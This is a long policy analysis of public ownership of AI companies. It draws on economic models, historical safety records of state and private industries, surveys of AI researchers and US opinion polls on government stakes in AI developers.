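This reply removes much, but not all, of the difference between a tax and a stake. Share prices reflect expected profits many years ahead, so a fund could lose hundreds of billions of dollars on the day a government announced a strict rule. Tax revenue would fall more slowly, and voters would find it harder to connect the fall to the rule. A 50% stake also gives a government a much larger interest in profits than the 21% federal tax on them does. Schneier and Nathan Sanders are right that a large public shareholding would make strict regulation politically harder, but they don't show that a government that relied on AI taxes wouldn't also be tempted to avoid it.

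### A model of a socially minded developer

A publicly owned developer that puts safety first would have to compete with companies that don't. *Can Socially Minded Governance Control the Artificial General Intelligence Beast?* (Gans, 2025) concludes that a developer that puts safety first would fail. The article, published in *Management Science*, grew out of the crisis over Altman's dismissal.

Gans deliberately chooses assumptions that favour the safety-minded side: AGI is possible and its risks are real, but developers can make a safe version cheaply, and some funders will give up profit to support it. Gans considers two developers. One is socially minded and wants to minimise the use of unrestricted AGI, but it has to break even. The other is an ordinary firm that wants profit. Gans also assumes that some users will pay extra for an unrestricted version, while others don't care which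 they get.

First, both developers decide how hard to race. Once one of them has AGI, the other decides whether to pay to develop its own. Finally, they set prices and users choose. Each developer anticipates the later stages, so the analysis starts with the last one.

Suppose, for example, that models cost nothing to run and that 100 people would each pay $50 for a safe one. For an unrestricted model, 20 of them would pay $110, another 20 would pay $75, and the remaining 60 would still pay only $50. If the firm is the only seller, it earns the most by selling the unrestricted model to the first 20 for $110 and the safe one to the other 80 for $50, which brings in $6,200. If the socially minded developer is the only seller, it sells only the safe model and earns $5,000. The firm therefore has more to gain from winning the race and can afford to spend more on it.

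Suppose the socially minded developer wins anyway, and that developing AGI costs each of them $900. The firm can still enter the market, but it will offer only the unrestricted model, because two sellers of the safe model would keep undercutting each other. The socially minded developer has to charge at least $15 to recover its $900. This competition leads the firm to lower its price for the dangerous, unrestricted model to just under $40, where it does best, and 40 people buy it, twice as many as when the firm was alone.

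To win over the keenest 20 as well, the socially minded developer would have to pay them $60 each to use the safe model, because they value the unrestricted one at $60 more and the firm would cut its price almost to zero rather than lose them. The developer can't tell who those 20 are, so it would have to pay all 100 people, or $6,000 in total. Letting the firm win the race would do less harm, so the outcome is the same as if the developer didn't exist.

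There is one exception, in which the socially minded developer could keep unrestricted AGI off the market by getting there first. If entering the market cost the firm $2,000, it would stay out, because it could expect only about $1,600 in sales. But in *Would OpenAI's High-Minded Goals have ever worked?*, a plainer account of the model, Gans thinks the firm would more likely profit from entering, and the developer would still have to win the race against a richer rival.

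### Does the model apply to a state?

Unlike Gans's developer, a state doesn't have to break even, so it could pay the $6,000. More importantly, it can forbid the unrestricted model. In the example, the firm would then sell the safe version to all 100 people and take in $5,000, and the state would not have to own a developer or pay subsidies.

The ability to pay matters because Gans changed the argument. In an earlier working paper, *Can Socially-Minded Governance Control the AGI Beast?*, the socially minded developer had neither the incentive nor the ability to minimise the use of unrestricted AGI. In the published article it could do so, but only at a prohibitive cost. The US Treasury might be able to afford a cost that would ruin a charity.

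The model fits Schneier's public option better than Senator Sanders's fund. A public option is a separate developer that competes with private ones, and this competition could lower the price of unrestricted models and increase their use unless the state also banned or taxed them. Sanders's fund would own a half stake in the private firms. If it voted for safety at every large American developer, no large domestic rival would be left to sell what the others held back.

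Neither approach works well beyond the state's borders. The United States can't forbid a Chinese company to build an unrestricted model, and it would struggle to stop Americans from downloading one whose weights were public. Against foreign developers, a national project is therefore much like Gans's charity, though it would have more money. Gans accepts this and concludes that lasting safety points towards a global, government-run effort.

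The model also assumes that the socially minded developer has good intentions, which critics of government ownership doubt a state would have. It measures harm by how many people use unrestricted AGI, so it leaves out the risk that a single reckless training run could cause a catastrophe. In that case, cutting the number of users from 40 to 20 would hardly help.

### Races between states

Governments have their own reasons to build AGI quickly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has supported a strategy in which a coalition of democracies gains a clear lead in powerful AI, even if only temporarily. The physicist Max Tegmark argues in *The Hopium Wars* that an AGI race between the United States and China would have no human winner, because whoever built AGI first would lose control of it.

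Nationalisation would not end a race of that kind and could make it worse. China might see a US government project as a weapons programme, whereas it would see a private company as a commercial rival. Reducing that risk is one attraction of the wide foreign shareholding that Bostrom proposes. But a government that ran its country's only AGI project could negotiate a slowdown directly and carry it out without policing several companies.

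Chinese coal mining shows that deaths in state mines can rise sharply when the government pushes for rapid growth, even with no shareholders seeking profits. In the first eight years of the People's Republic, around 700 miners a year died in state mines, according to Wang. During the Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign for rapid industrial growth, coal output doubled in a year and then rose by another 37%. Deaths in state mines reached 5,098 in 1959 and 6,036 in 1960. Wang thinks this was probably because zealous local governments opened hundreds of mines with little thought for safety.

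### Power in the hands of the government

AGI could make even a careful public owner very hard to remove from office. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) starts from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea that free societies survive in a "narrow corridor", where the state is strong enough to enforce the law and society is strong enough to restrain the state. AGI could push a country out of this corridor by turning the state into a "despotic Leviathan" that uses AGI to watch and control people, or an "absent Leviathan" that loses its authority to private groups with AGI of their own.

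Public ownership would guard against the second danger but increase the first. Governments have always needed the cooperation of soldiers, police officers, tax inspectors and clerks, who can refuse an illegal order or tell a journalist about it. AGI could do much of their work. A private developer could refuse to supply it for carrying out illegal orders, or challenge a demand to do so in court. The managers of a nationalised developer would find it much harder to refuse, because the government could replace them.

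Private ownership is only a partial safeguard. A government can buy AI services from whichever company is most willing to sell them, and the companies have their own political ambitions. But a government that wants to misuse AI still has to win over or defeat someone outside the government.

The strength of this objection depends on the kind of ownership. A 5% stake without voting rights gives a government almost no new power over its citizens, while full nationalisation gives it a great deal, which then passes to whoever wins the next election. Senator Sanders's fund lies in between. Its commission could block decisions at AI companies but would have no right to use their models for policing or surveillance. A president determined to abuse the technology would first have to change the law or get around the commission.

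### The safety record of public owners

Governments have run mines, railways and power stations for generations, so there is some evidence on whether public owners are more careful than private ones. Most of it comes from comparisons in which ownership was not the only difference.

Chinese coal mining provides some evidence for state ownership, but it isn't a clean comparison of public and private owners. In the 1990s, Wang reports, the death rate in small township and village mines was almost ten times that in state mines. China Brief's *Safety Challenges in China's Coal Mining Industry* reports that small mines had 74% of the deaths and 36% of the output in 2005, which works out to about five times as many deaths per tonne as in other mines. But townships and villages owned some of the small mines themselves. The small mines also had worse equipment and untrained workers, and they could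 not spread the cost of safety over as much coal.

China Brief blames much of the danger in the mines on the lack of legal protection for private owners, who had little reason to invest in safety when the government might close their mines at any time. A long political fight over whether to nationalise AI companies could likewise give their owners less reason to invest in safety.

China's state coal mines became less careful about safety once they had to cover their own costs. The government paid for much of their safety equipment until 1988. After it withdrew that money and freed coal prices, the mines spent far less on safety than they were supposed to. Between 1996 and 2000, they were meant to spend 840 million yuan a year on ventilation and on preventing hazards such as gas and dust, but they spent about 400 million. A public AI fund that needed dividends could put similar pressure on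 the companies it owned.

Regulation seems to have mattered at least as much as ownership for mine safety. In 2004, American mines, which are privately owned, had 0.03 deaths per million tonnes of coal, against 3.08 in China. Part of the gap exists because far more American coal lies near the surface, but Wang also credits the federal safety agency that began work in 1978. China's record has improved greatly since 2003, and Wright (2021) argues in *The Political Economy of China's Dramatically Improved Coal Safety Record* that government commitment and policy were central to the improvement.

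Evidence from privatisation is no clearer. In *Privatization and Multi-Fatality Disasters*, Beck and Watterson (2022) counted British accidents that killed ten or more people. There were 1.11 a year from 1970 to 1978 and 1.42 a year (27 in total) from 1979 to 1997, when Conservative governments were selling state companies. That increase could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.624). The rate then fell to 0.40 a year from 1998 to 2007, a change much less likely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.019).

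Beck and Watterson's figures don't support their claim of robust evidence that privatisation led to more disasters. The disaster rate was lowest after 1997, when most of the privatised companies were still private. Some of the worst accidents, such as the sinking of the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, happened at companies that had not been privatised. The Clapham Junction rail crash of 1988, which killed 35 people, happened while the state still owned the railway. An earlier review of 11 studies, which Beck and Watterson dispute, found no robust link between privatisation and injuries.

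The evidence from Polish forestry has a similar problem. Grzywiński, Skonieczna and colleagues (2020), in *The Influence of the Privatization Process on Accident Rates*, found that the death rate was twice as high in private forestry as in public. But the state forests had handed nearly all the most dangerous work, especially felling trees, to private contractors, so the change of owner may have moved deaths from the public figures to the private ones.

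The best-designed study concerns American nuclear power, although it tests the effect of profit pressure rather than state ownership. Around 2000, about half of US reactors passed from utilities with regulated prices to companies that sold electricity on the open market. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared changes in safety at these reactors with changes at the rest, to account for nationwide trends. Unplanned power changes, fires, serious enforcement actions and workers' radiation exposure all fell at the transferred reactors, though accidents were so rare that the estimates are imprecise. The transferred reactors also produced more electricity.

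Zhen Lei and Chen-Hao Tsai re-examined the data in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns, which disappeared when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman published a reply. Even if Lei and Tsai are right, the reactors did not become more dangerous when their owners stood to profit more.

Hausman suggests that this is because an idle reactor loses a lot of money, so a profit-seeking owner wants to avoid accidents that would shut it down. This incentive only works if a strong regulator can close an unsafe plant, and an owner who expects the plant to close soon anyway has less reason to repair it. An AI company could also lose a lot of money if regulators could switch off its models after a serious failure. Teodoro and Konisky's work suggests that regulators would find it harder to threaten a government-owned company in this way.

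## What do AI researchers say about public ownership and about halting research?

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, published a survey of AI researchers in March 2025 (AAAI, 2025). Of those who replied, 82% thought AGI systems should be publicly owned if private entities developed them, and 70% opposed the idea of halting AGI research until there is a way to fully control such systems.

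Both figures come from a few hundred volunteers. They are decent evidence of which way those researchers leaned, but only weakly indicate how many AI researchers hold either view.

### Who answered the AAAI survey

The survey was part of the work on a report about the future of AI research. A panel of 24 experienced researchers, chaired by AAAI's president, Francesca Rossi, worked on the report from summer 2024 to spring 2025. It covers 17 topics, including reasoning, ethics and AGI (AIhub, 2025). The Computing Community Consortium (CCC), an American research body, held roundtables with AI researchers on similar questions that spring. CCC's *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (2025) describes the AAAI survey as one way the panel gathered input. The panel mainly wanted its colleagues' views on research, so it had little reason to design the survey as a careful poll on ownership.

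AAAI's staff sent out the survey while the panel was working. It was meant for the whole AAAI community, and 475 people replied. About 67% gave a university or other academic body as their main affiliation, and 19% gave a corporate research group. About a fifth were students. Just over half were in North America, and most of the others were in Asia and Europe. AAAI's account of the survey doesn't include the number of people invited, so readers can't calculate a response rate from it.

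Probably well under 475 people answered the AGI questions, because respondents could choose their topics. Slightly over 55% of respondents, about 260 people, answered the questions on reasoning, and only 31%, about 147 people, answered those on embodied AI (AI with a physical body, such as a robot). For two other topics, the number of respondents can be estimated from the decimals in AAAI's percentages. On AI agents, 68.86%, 54.49% and 41.32% correspond to 115, 91 and 69 people out of 167. The percentages on ethics and safety similarly imply about 160 respondents.

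If similar numbers of people answered the AGI questions, the 82% comes from between 150 and 260 people. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* reports another AGI result as a share of all 475 respondents, which is correct only if all of them answered the questions on that topic.

### How far off the figures could be

The table applies the usual formula for the margin of error to three possible numbers of respondents.

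| People answering | Margin on the 82% | Margin on the 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 475 | 3.5 points | 4.1 points |
| 260 | 4.7 points | 5.6 points |
| 160 | 6.0 points | 7.1 points |

These margins assume a random sample, but people chose whether to reply and which topics to answer. Those with strong views on AGI were presumably more likely to reply and to answer the questions about it.

If the AAAI community were evenly split on public ownership, supporters would have had to be 4.6 times as likely as opponents to answer the question (0.82 ÷ 0.18) for the survey to show 82% support. Self-selection that strong seems unlikely, so a majority of this community probably does support public ownership, even if the true figure is some way below 82%. If the community were evenly split on a halt, opponents would have had to be only 2.3 times as likely as supporters to answer for the survey to show the majority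 it found against one. This is easier to imagine, since people whose own work is aimed at AGI had good reason to pick that topic and to oppose a halt, although people who fear AGI and want a halt also had good reason to pick it.

The shortage of company researchers has a limited effect on the total. For example, if 65% of them and 86% of other respondents favoured public ownership, the total would be 82%, given that 19% of respondents worked at companies. If half had worked at companies, the total would be about 76%. But most company researchers don't work at the few developers that a public owner would take over, and those who do might answer differently.

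### The wording of the two questions

AAAI's report briefly summarizes the survey answers in each chapter, and the 82% and 70% figures come from the chapter on AGI. Journalists paraphrased the results, sometimes changing what the respondents had agreed to. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* and RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) differ from AAAI's report on important points.

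| Account | Ownership | Halt |
|---|---|---|
| AAAI | 82%: AGI should be publicly owned if private entities develop it | 70% oppose halting AGI research until there is a way to fully control the systems |
| The Decoder | 82%: AGI from private companies should be "publicly controlled" | 70% oppose pausing research until safety mechanisms are in place |
| RTInsights | Not reported | The majority either doesn't support a halt or thinks it unenforceable |

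Public ownership does not necessarily give the public control, so a respondent who only wanted the public to share in the profits could have agreed with AAAI's version but not with The Decoder's. Gizmodo quotes AAAI's conclusion that researchers prioritise "safety, ethical governance, benefit-sharing, and gradual innovation", a list that mixes control with income.

The ownership result also doesn't specify which public would own AGI, how much of it they would own, or whether the developers' shareholders would be paid. A supporter of Sanders's 50% fund could have agreed, and so could someone who wanted an international laboratory like CERN. Some researchers may have been thinking of published weights that anyone can use. The 82% therefore supported a broad principle, and any particular scheme would probably get less support.

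Respondents also had little to lose by agreeing with the principle at the time. In the same survey, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. For them, public ownership of AGI was a rule for a distant technology and did not mean taking shares in OpenAI or Google. By September 2026, OpenAI's president was speaking of "the AGI era". Someone who still works for a developer, or owns its stock, might now answer more cautiously. Answers about an immediate halt may also have changed, because people who thought AGI was far off in 2025 had little reason to support one.

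Halting research until AGI can be fully controlled is a very strict condition. People don't fully control cars or power stations, and a researcher could reasonably think that nobody will ever fully control a system as complex as AGI, which would make the halt permanent. The Decoder's version, a pause until safety mechanisms are in place, has a condition that is much easier to meet, and some of the 70% might have accepted it.

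RTInsights raises a different problem. If respondents could choose an answer such as "a halt would be unenforceable", the 70% would combine people who want the research to continue with people who would like to stop it but think nobody can. If 25 of the 70 points came from the second group, only 45% would reject a halt in principle, and as many as 55% might accept one that governments could enforce. AAAI's summary and The Decoder both describe the 70% simply as opposed, and RTInsights does not say how many people gave each reason. The 70% is good evidence that most respondents did not back the halt as described, but it doesn't show that most would oppose a halt that every country had agreed to and could verify.

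The survey also found that 77% of respondents put designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of pursuing AGI directly, while 23% put AGI first. The figures add up to 100%, so respondents apparently had to choose one. A researcher who thought AGI could be built with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit had no obvious way to say so. The choice was also a little lopsided, since few people would openly favour an unacceptable level of risk.

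### Why researchers could want both

If the same people answered both questions, at least 52% of them (82 + 70 − 100) supported public ownership and opposed halting research. By the same arithmetic, at least 47% put an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of AGI and also opposed a halt.

These answers are consistent because the first question is about who should own AGI once it exists, and the second is about whether to keep trying to build it. A state could take over a developer and continue all its research, as governments have done with other technologies. Researchers who worry about a few companies controlling AGI may see public ownership as a safeguard that makes a halt less necessary.

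In a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, about 41% saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, compared with 21% of the public (cited in O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*). People who expect large benefits will be reluctant to stop the research, and those who also expect large risks will want somebody to supervise it.

The AAAI answers on ethics and safety fit this explanation. When asked how to make AI safer, 72% of respondents chose technical research, 74% education and 61% regulation. Oddly, regulation got less support than public ownership, a far more drastic step. But the ethics question let people select several strategies from a list, and a different mix of respondents may have answered it. People often agree with a statement put to them even if they would not have chosen it from a list. Experiments on question wording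 show that such details can change a result a lot, so the gap is a reason to treat the 82% support for public ownership with caution.

Self-interest probably played some part. A halt would stop many respondents' work, whereas public ownership would mostly cost the shareholders of a few companies. Public ownership might even help academics, who made up two-thirds of the respondents, by letting them study the models directly. AAAI's chapter on ethics notes that universities are not developing the leading models, because of their scale and cost, and asks whether academic researchers need much larger computing budgets. The researchers could still be right to support public ownership, but they are not neutral.

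The two preferences could still clash, because a public that owned AGI might vote to stop it. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) found that the public agreed more than researchers did that developers should never build AI capable of subjective experience, which is different from AGI. On a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement), researchers averaged −0.70 and the public averaged 0.20.

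The researchers in that survey also disagreed with a government ban (−0.91). They disagreed more strongly that governments should do nothing and never regulate (−1.17), and they supported developers putting safeguards in place now (0.79). About 250 researchers answered each of these questions. Much as in the AAAI survey, most of them want the work to continue under some kind of restraint.

### What researchers worry about without prompting

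O'Donovan and colleagues, at University College London, ran a much larger survey. They invited 99,516 people, chosen at random from researchers who had written AI papers posted online between January 2020 and February 2024, and collected answers from June 20 to July 22, 2024. Their analysis covers 4,260 people in at least 92 countries.

O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. About 5.3% of those invited finished it, and the 4,260 people in the analysis make up 4.3% of those invited. With that many respondents, the margin of error from chance alone would be about 1.5 points, but this doesn't account for the 19 in 20 invited people who are missing from the results. The researchers assume there was some self-selection. Their survey still has an advantage over AAAI's because they started from a known list and reported how many people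 on it they invited.

The survey's reported results include no question about who should own AI, but they do relate to some of the reasons people give for public ownership. A majority of the researchers agreed that the technology industry plays too big a role in setting priorities for AI research, and most wanted advanced models to be open-source. The survey did not define "open-source" or AGI.

One question was, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 people who wrote a reply, 3.9% mentioned the concentration of power, 3.2% development driven by profit, and 2.1% the conduct of the big technology companies. A reply could count under up to three headings, so at most 9.2% of people raised any of these concerns. One respondent complained that AI is "owned and governed by people who are only interested in money and power". About 0.1% mentioned the public's lack of involvement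 in decisions about AI. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6%, and 3.4% mentioned existential risk.

This is consistent with the 82%, because the question allowed only one worry, and a researcher could be most concerned about fraud and still think that the public should own AGI. But it does suggest that most researchers will endorse public ownership when a survey raises it, but not bring it up themselves. Politicians who promised to act on the 82% might find few researchers willing to campaign for public ownership.

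According to the fuller report on the same survey (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025), researchers want the public involved "downstream, not upstream", meaning after the research rather than while scientists are deciding what to work on. This finding is more awkward for anyone who wants democratic control. Researchers might welcome a public owner that shared out the profits but resent one that told them which models to train.

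Only a quarter of researchers thought AI companies should be free to train on any publicly available text or images. Support for limiting companies to work whose creators had given explicit permission was similar in academia (47%) and industry (43%). Many researchers appear to share Sanders's complaint about training data, though licence fees could address it without a public shareholding.

### Slower research without a halt

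O'Donovan and colleagues also asked researchers whether AI should be developed as quickly as possible. About four in ten disagreed and 29% agreed, according to Tech Brew (2025), which leaves roughly three in ten with no clear view. Disagreeing is a much milder position than supporting a halt. A researcher who wants six more months of testing before each release would disagree, but could still oppose the halt in the AAAI survey.

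Of the researchers surveyed, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% neither agreed nor disagreed. Those who thought it inevitable were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. They were also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry, though only 5% did so, compared with 1% of those who did not think AGI inevitable. Perhaps people who are sure that somebody will build AGI see little point in waiting, or enthusiasts for AGI may be more inclined to believe in it. The survey data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

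Researchers in companies and universities agreed on some questions, but those in companies were more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks. If company researchers are also less worried themselves, a survey with more of them would probably show more opposition to a halt.

### Forecasts, expert panels and futurists

Older surveys mostly asked researchers what they thought would happen. The best known is the 2023 *Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, in which 2,778 researchers estimated when AI would reach various milestones and how likely it was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power. O'Donovan and colleagues object that the survey treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and that its questions leave little room for other concerns. They also note that the organisation behind it focuses on existential risk. In Scientific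 American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, AI researchers made similar complaints about how an AI survey framed its questions and about its funders' links to effective altruism, a movement that has come to see AI as a threat on the scale of nuclear weapons.

The criticism is fair, but it applies less to questions about ownership, because a researcher who supports public ownership is stating a preference, which can't be wrong in the way a forecast can. For the same reason, the answer carries no special authority. Someone can know how to train a model without knowing whether a government would run the company well, and an economist or a constitutional lawyer may know more about that. The AAAI survey is useful because a public owner would have to employ AI researchers, who could make public ownership fail by leaving.

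Surveys of hand-picked experts can be skewed by the choice of whom to invite. In 2023, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, invited 92 experts from AGI developers, universities and civil society to judge 50 safety and governance practices for developers, such as testing models for dangerous abilities. The practices did not include a change of owner. Of the 51 experts who replied, GovAI's *New Survey* reported that 98% somewhat or strongly agreed with several of the practices. The 55% response rate is far higher than UCL's, but people who already work on AI governance are likely to favour more of it.

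Transpolitica's *Key open questions about the transition to AGI*, from a group interested in the long-term future, invited people to answer questions about how the world should manage the arrival of AGI. It states that it is not an opinion poll. Its page includes selected comments from participants alongside the questions, and the results were meant to feed into a study by the Millennium Project, a network of futurists. A survey like this is useful for finding arguments that a panel of researchers might not think of. Its percentages don't show what AI researchers in general think, because anyone interested in AGI could take part and people without that interest had no reason to.

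### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building better ones.

The letter is compatible with the AAAI result. Most of the surveyed researchers opposed a halt, while the signatories wanted a way to slow down, and a person can want governments to be able to slow or stop research without wanting them to stop it today. If some of the 70% in the AAAI survey opposed a halt only because they thought it would be unenforceable, the tools that the signatories asked for might change their minds.

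The number of signatures doesn't show what share of AI company employees agree with the letter, though it is much larger than the 90 or so company researchers in the AAAI survey. If 11,000 people had a chance to sign, 1,100 signatures would be 10% of them, but if 110,000 did, it would be 1%. We also can't distinguish employees who disagreed from those who never saw the letter. Some who agreed may not have signed because they feared for their jobs, so the signatures could understate support as easily as overstate it.

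Signatures on open letters can be a misleading guide to what the field thinks. An earlier letter, published in March 2023 by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, called for a pause on giant AI experiments. AAAI's report notes that "a good number of leading academic researchers" signed statements of this kind, yet 70% of the AAAI respondents opposed a halt.

Signing a letter takes more commitment than answering an anonymous survey, especially when the letter concerns the signatory's own employer. *Pacing the Frontier* is therefore good evidence that some people inside the companies, who may know things that outsiders don't, are concerned about the speed of AI development. To find out how widespread that concern is, a pollster would have to survey a random sample of the companies' staff and give them a way to disagree.

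## What does the public say about owning AI companies?

In American polls between June and September 2026, support for public ownership of companies ranged from 19% to 69%. Support was highest in a question about Senator Sanders's plan to move half of AI companies' stock into a public fund. It was lowest in a question that didn't mention AI and asked whether the federal government should own part of any US company.

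### Support for Sanders's fund

The polling company Verasight surveyed 1,690 US adults on June 18 and 19, 2026. Sanders introduced his bill on the first day, so most respondents had probably heard little about it. According to Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), half the respondents read that "a Senator" had recently proposed making AI companies "transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public". The other half read the same text with "Senator Bernie Sanders" in place of "a Senator". Both groups then answered the question "Do you support or oppose this proposal?"

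| Answer | "A Senator" (849 people) | "Senator Bernie Sanders" (841 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly support | 21% | 24% |
| Somewhat support | 48% | 40% |
| Somewhat oppose | 20% | 21% |
| Strongly oppose | 12% | 15% |
| Total support | 69% | 64% |

When the question didn't name Sanders, 82% of Democrats, 77% of independents and 59% of Republicans supported the plan, according to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026). When it did, Republican support fell to 48%. Verasight gives no matching figures for Democrats and independents, but their support probably changed little on average. The first three figures average to the overall 69% only if roughly half the sample was Republican, which is plausible if Verasight counted independents who lean Republican as Republicans. An 11-point fall among half the sample would lower overall support by about 5 points, which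 accounts for the whole drop.

With groups of this size, chance alone could produce a gap of about 5 points. The Republican gap is probably too large for that.

Younger people were more likely to support the plan. Without Sanders's name, 81% of those under 30 supported it, compared with 62% of those aged 65 and over. With his name, the figures were 69% and 57%.

Much of this support may be weak. In the version without Sanders's name, 68% of people chose one of the two "somewhat" answers, and nobody could answer "not sure". The question also left out most of what the bill would do, including that existing shareholders would get no compensation, that the fund could vote on company decisions, and that Americans might receive a yearly payment. Respondents could have supported the plan because they wanted the money, wanted power over the companies, or disliked AI companies. In the same survey,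 37% thought AI companies did more harm than good and 27% thought the opposite.

Verasight's chief executive, Benjamin Leff, told CNBC that the public sees such funds as a way to distribute the gains from AI, according to Financial Express' *Tech layoffs are surging*. That may be why people answered as they did, but the survey didn't ask for their reasons.

Verasight recruits some panel members through randomly chosen addresses and phone numbers, while others opt in through online targeting. It weights the answers by characteristics such as age, education, party and 2024 vote. The margin of error is 2.8 points for the whole sample and about 4 for each half. Even with an error of that size, a majority would support the fund under either wording.

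### Government stakes in US companies

Support was far lower when CNBC asked about government ownership of companies in general. It surveyed 1,000 registered voters from July 8 to 12, 2026, with the polling firms Hart Research Associates and Public Opinion Strategies. 19% said it was appropriate for the federal government to own part of US-based companies, 49% said it was not, and 32% were undecided, according to Opinion Today (2026), a newsletter about polls. The margin of error was 3.1 points.

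CNBC rightly saw the large undecided group as room for persuasion, but the government would have to win over nearly all of these voters to get a majority, since 19% and 32% add up to only 51%.

Voters already had examples of government ownership to judge by. Wilkins, a CNBC reporter, cited a Council on Foreign Relations count of 30 deals by the Trump administration, worth almost $27 billion in total. The government's stake in Intel had grown from $8.9 billion to $42 billion. Most voters still did not think the government should own shares in companies, though they may not have known about the Intel profit.

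An earlier poll suggests that people can dislike government stakes in principle and still accept a particular one. RMG Research surveyed about 1,000 people on August 25 and 26, 2025 on Trump's plan for the government to take 10% of Intel in return for about $9 billion in grants. The plan was favoured by 43% and opposed by 38%, while 19% were not sure (Napolitan News Service, 2025). When then asked whether it was appropriate for the government to take "a significant ownership stake in a private company", 23% said yes and 56% said no. So at least 20% of respondents favoured the Intel deal but did not say such stakes were appropriate.

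The Wall Street Journal got a very different result two months after CNBC's poll. It polled 1,500 registered voters from September 16 to 21, 2026, and 62% favoured federal ownership stakes in private companies, according to Bolt's *New Wall Street Journal Poll Should Terrify Anyone* (2026). *Populist Policies Win Bipartisan Support* (Goddard, 2026) quotes the Journal's conclusion that Americans in both parties now back price caps and other market interventions to make life more affordable. Opinion on government stakes is unlikely to have moved 43 points in one summer, so most of the gap probably comes from how the pollsters asked the question.

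### Public ownership and operation

A government that owned and operated AI companies would have far more control over them than Sanders's fund would. The writer Chance Phillips commissioned a poll of Democratic voters on such ownership from the Center for Strategic Politics, which released the results in September 2026 under the name of Liberal Currents, a political magazine. People's Policy Project published Phillips's article on the findings as *Popularist Public Ownership* (2026), and Jacobin republished it as *Public Ownership of Key Economic Sectors Is Popular* (2026).

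A supermajority of these Democrats supported public ownership and operation of health care and the electrical grid, and a slight majority supported it for railroads. Phillips writes that far more voters favoured it for AI than opposed it, but doesn't claim a majority, which suggests that support was below 50% and that many respondents were undecided. Grocery stores were among the industries Democrats were least interested in taking over.

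Democrats are more receptive to this idea than most voters. In a poll of 1,004 registered voters from February 28 to March 2, 2026, 55% of Democrats thought it would be good for the country to move from capitalism towards socialism, according to Fox News' *Socialism gaining ground among voters*. Among all voters, 38% thought so and 61% thought it would be bad. Many people link socialism with public ownership of AI, though the two aren't the same. When CBS News asked Americans in August 2026 what "socialism" meant to them, the most common answers involved government control or ownership.

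The pollster Brent Buchanan doubts that the growing interest in socialism amounts to a demand for public ownership. In Cygnal's *How Socialism & Negative Emotions Are Driving the Election and Trump Defection* (2026), he describes this interest as a mood of protest against the economy among voters who are thinking about housing, health care and corporate power.

Phillips argues that a Democrat could win the party's next presidential nomination by calling to nationalise popular targets, including AI. The poll offers some support for that, since it surveyed the party's own voters. Phillips overstates the Verasight survey's results, however, in calling Sanders's fund "incredibly popular across the political spectrum". Slightly less than half of the survey's Republicans supported the fund once they saw Sanders's name, and voters in a real campaign would know the plan was his.

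### Other ways to share the money

Some pollsters have asked about taxing AI companies instead of owning them. Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) reports a survey of 1,000 adults from June 3 to 8, 2026. It listed seven ideas for responding to AI and asked people to tick every one they would want policymakers to adopt.

| Idea | Share who ticked it |
|---|---|
| Tax AI companies and data centres and pay the money to all Americans as a dividend | 39.9% |
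| Free retraining programmes for workers | 37.3% |
| Easier access to unemployment benefits | 36.3% |
| Remove tax breaks and other incentives for data centres | 35.9% |
| Link student loan repayments to employment and income | 24.5% |
| Ban the use of AI | 17.7% |
| Do nothing | 8.7% |

More people ticked the dividend (39.9%) than any other idea, but its lead over the next three is too small to mean much. This figure can't be compared directly with the 69% for Sanders's fund, because people who didn't tick an idea may not have opposed it.

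People prefer jobs to direct payments, such as a dividend, when they have to choose. Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that also tests which messages win support for Democrats, surveyed 6,594 people through online panels on March 11, 2026. It asked which approach the government should put first in protecting people from AI job losses. In *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, the firm reports that 54% chose creating good-paying jobs, 17% chose giving people money directly, and 15% thought the government should not intervene.

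Many of the same respondents wanted AI companies to pay for job losses. To fund a programme for workers who lost their jobs to AI, 49% preferred a tax on the companies that profit most from AI, and 27% preferred a tax on people with more than $50 million. Trump voters (50%) and Harris voters (47%) chose the company tax at about the same rate. A majority (55%) agreed that tech companies should not make unlimited profits from AI and should be financially responsible for the jobs it eliminates, while 24% thought they should profit as much as the market allows.

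Blue Rose concludes that the public doesn't want the government "to run the industry or hand out checks". Its survey supports the claim about checks better than the claim about running the industry, because it presents no question about the government running AI companies. For Sanders's proposal, the preference for jobs over direct payments matters mainly for how Congress should spend the fund's money. Job creation may win public support more easily than $1,000 cheques.

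The same firm ran a much larger survey for CSAIP, a group that develops policies for sharing the gains from AI. CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) covers 79 policies, including a US sovereign wealth fund, "data dividends" and wage insurance. Respondents read short arguments for and against a policy, then had to support or oppose it, with no "undecided" option. This is a tougher test than Verasight's, which presented no objections to Sanders's plan.

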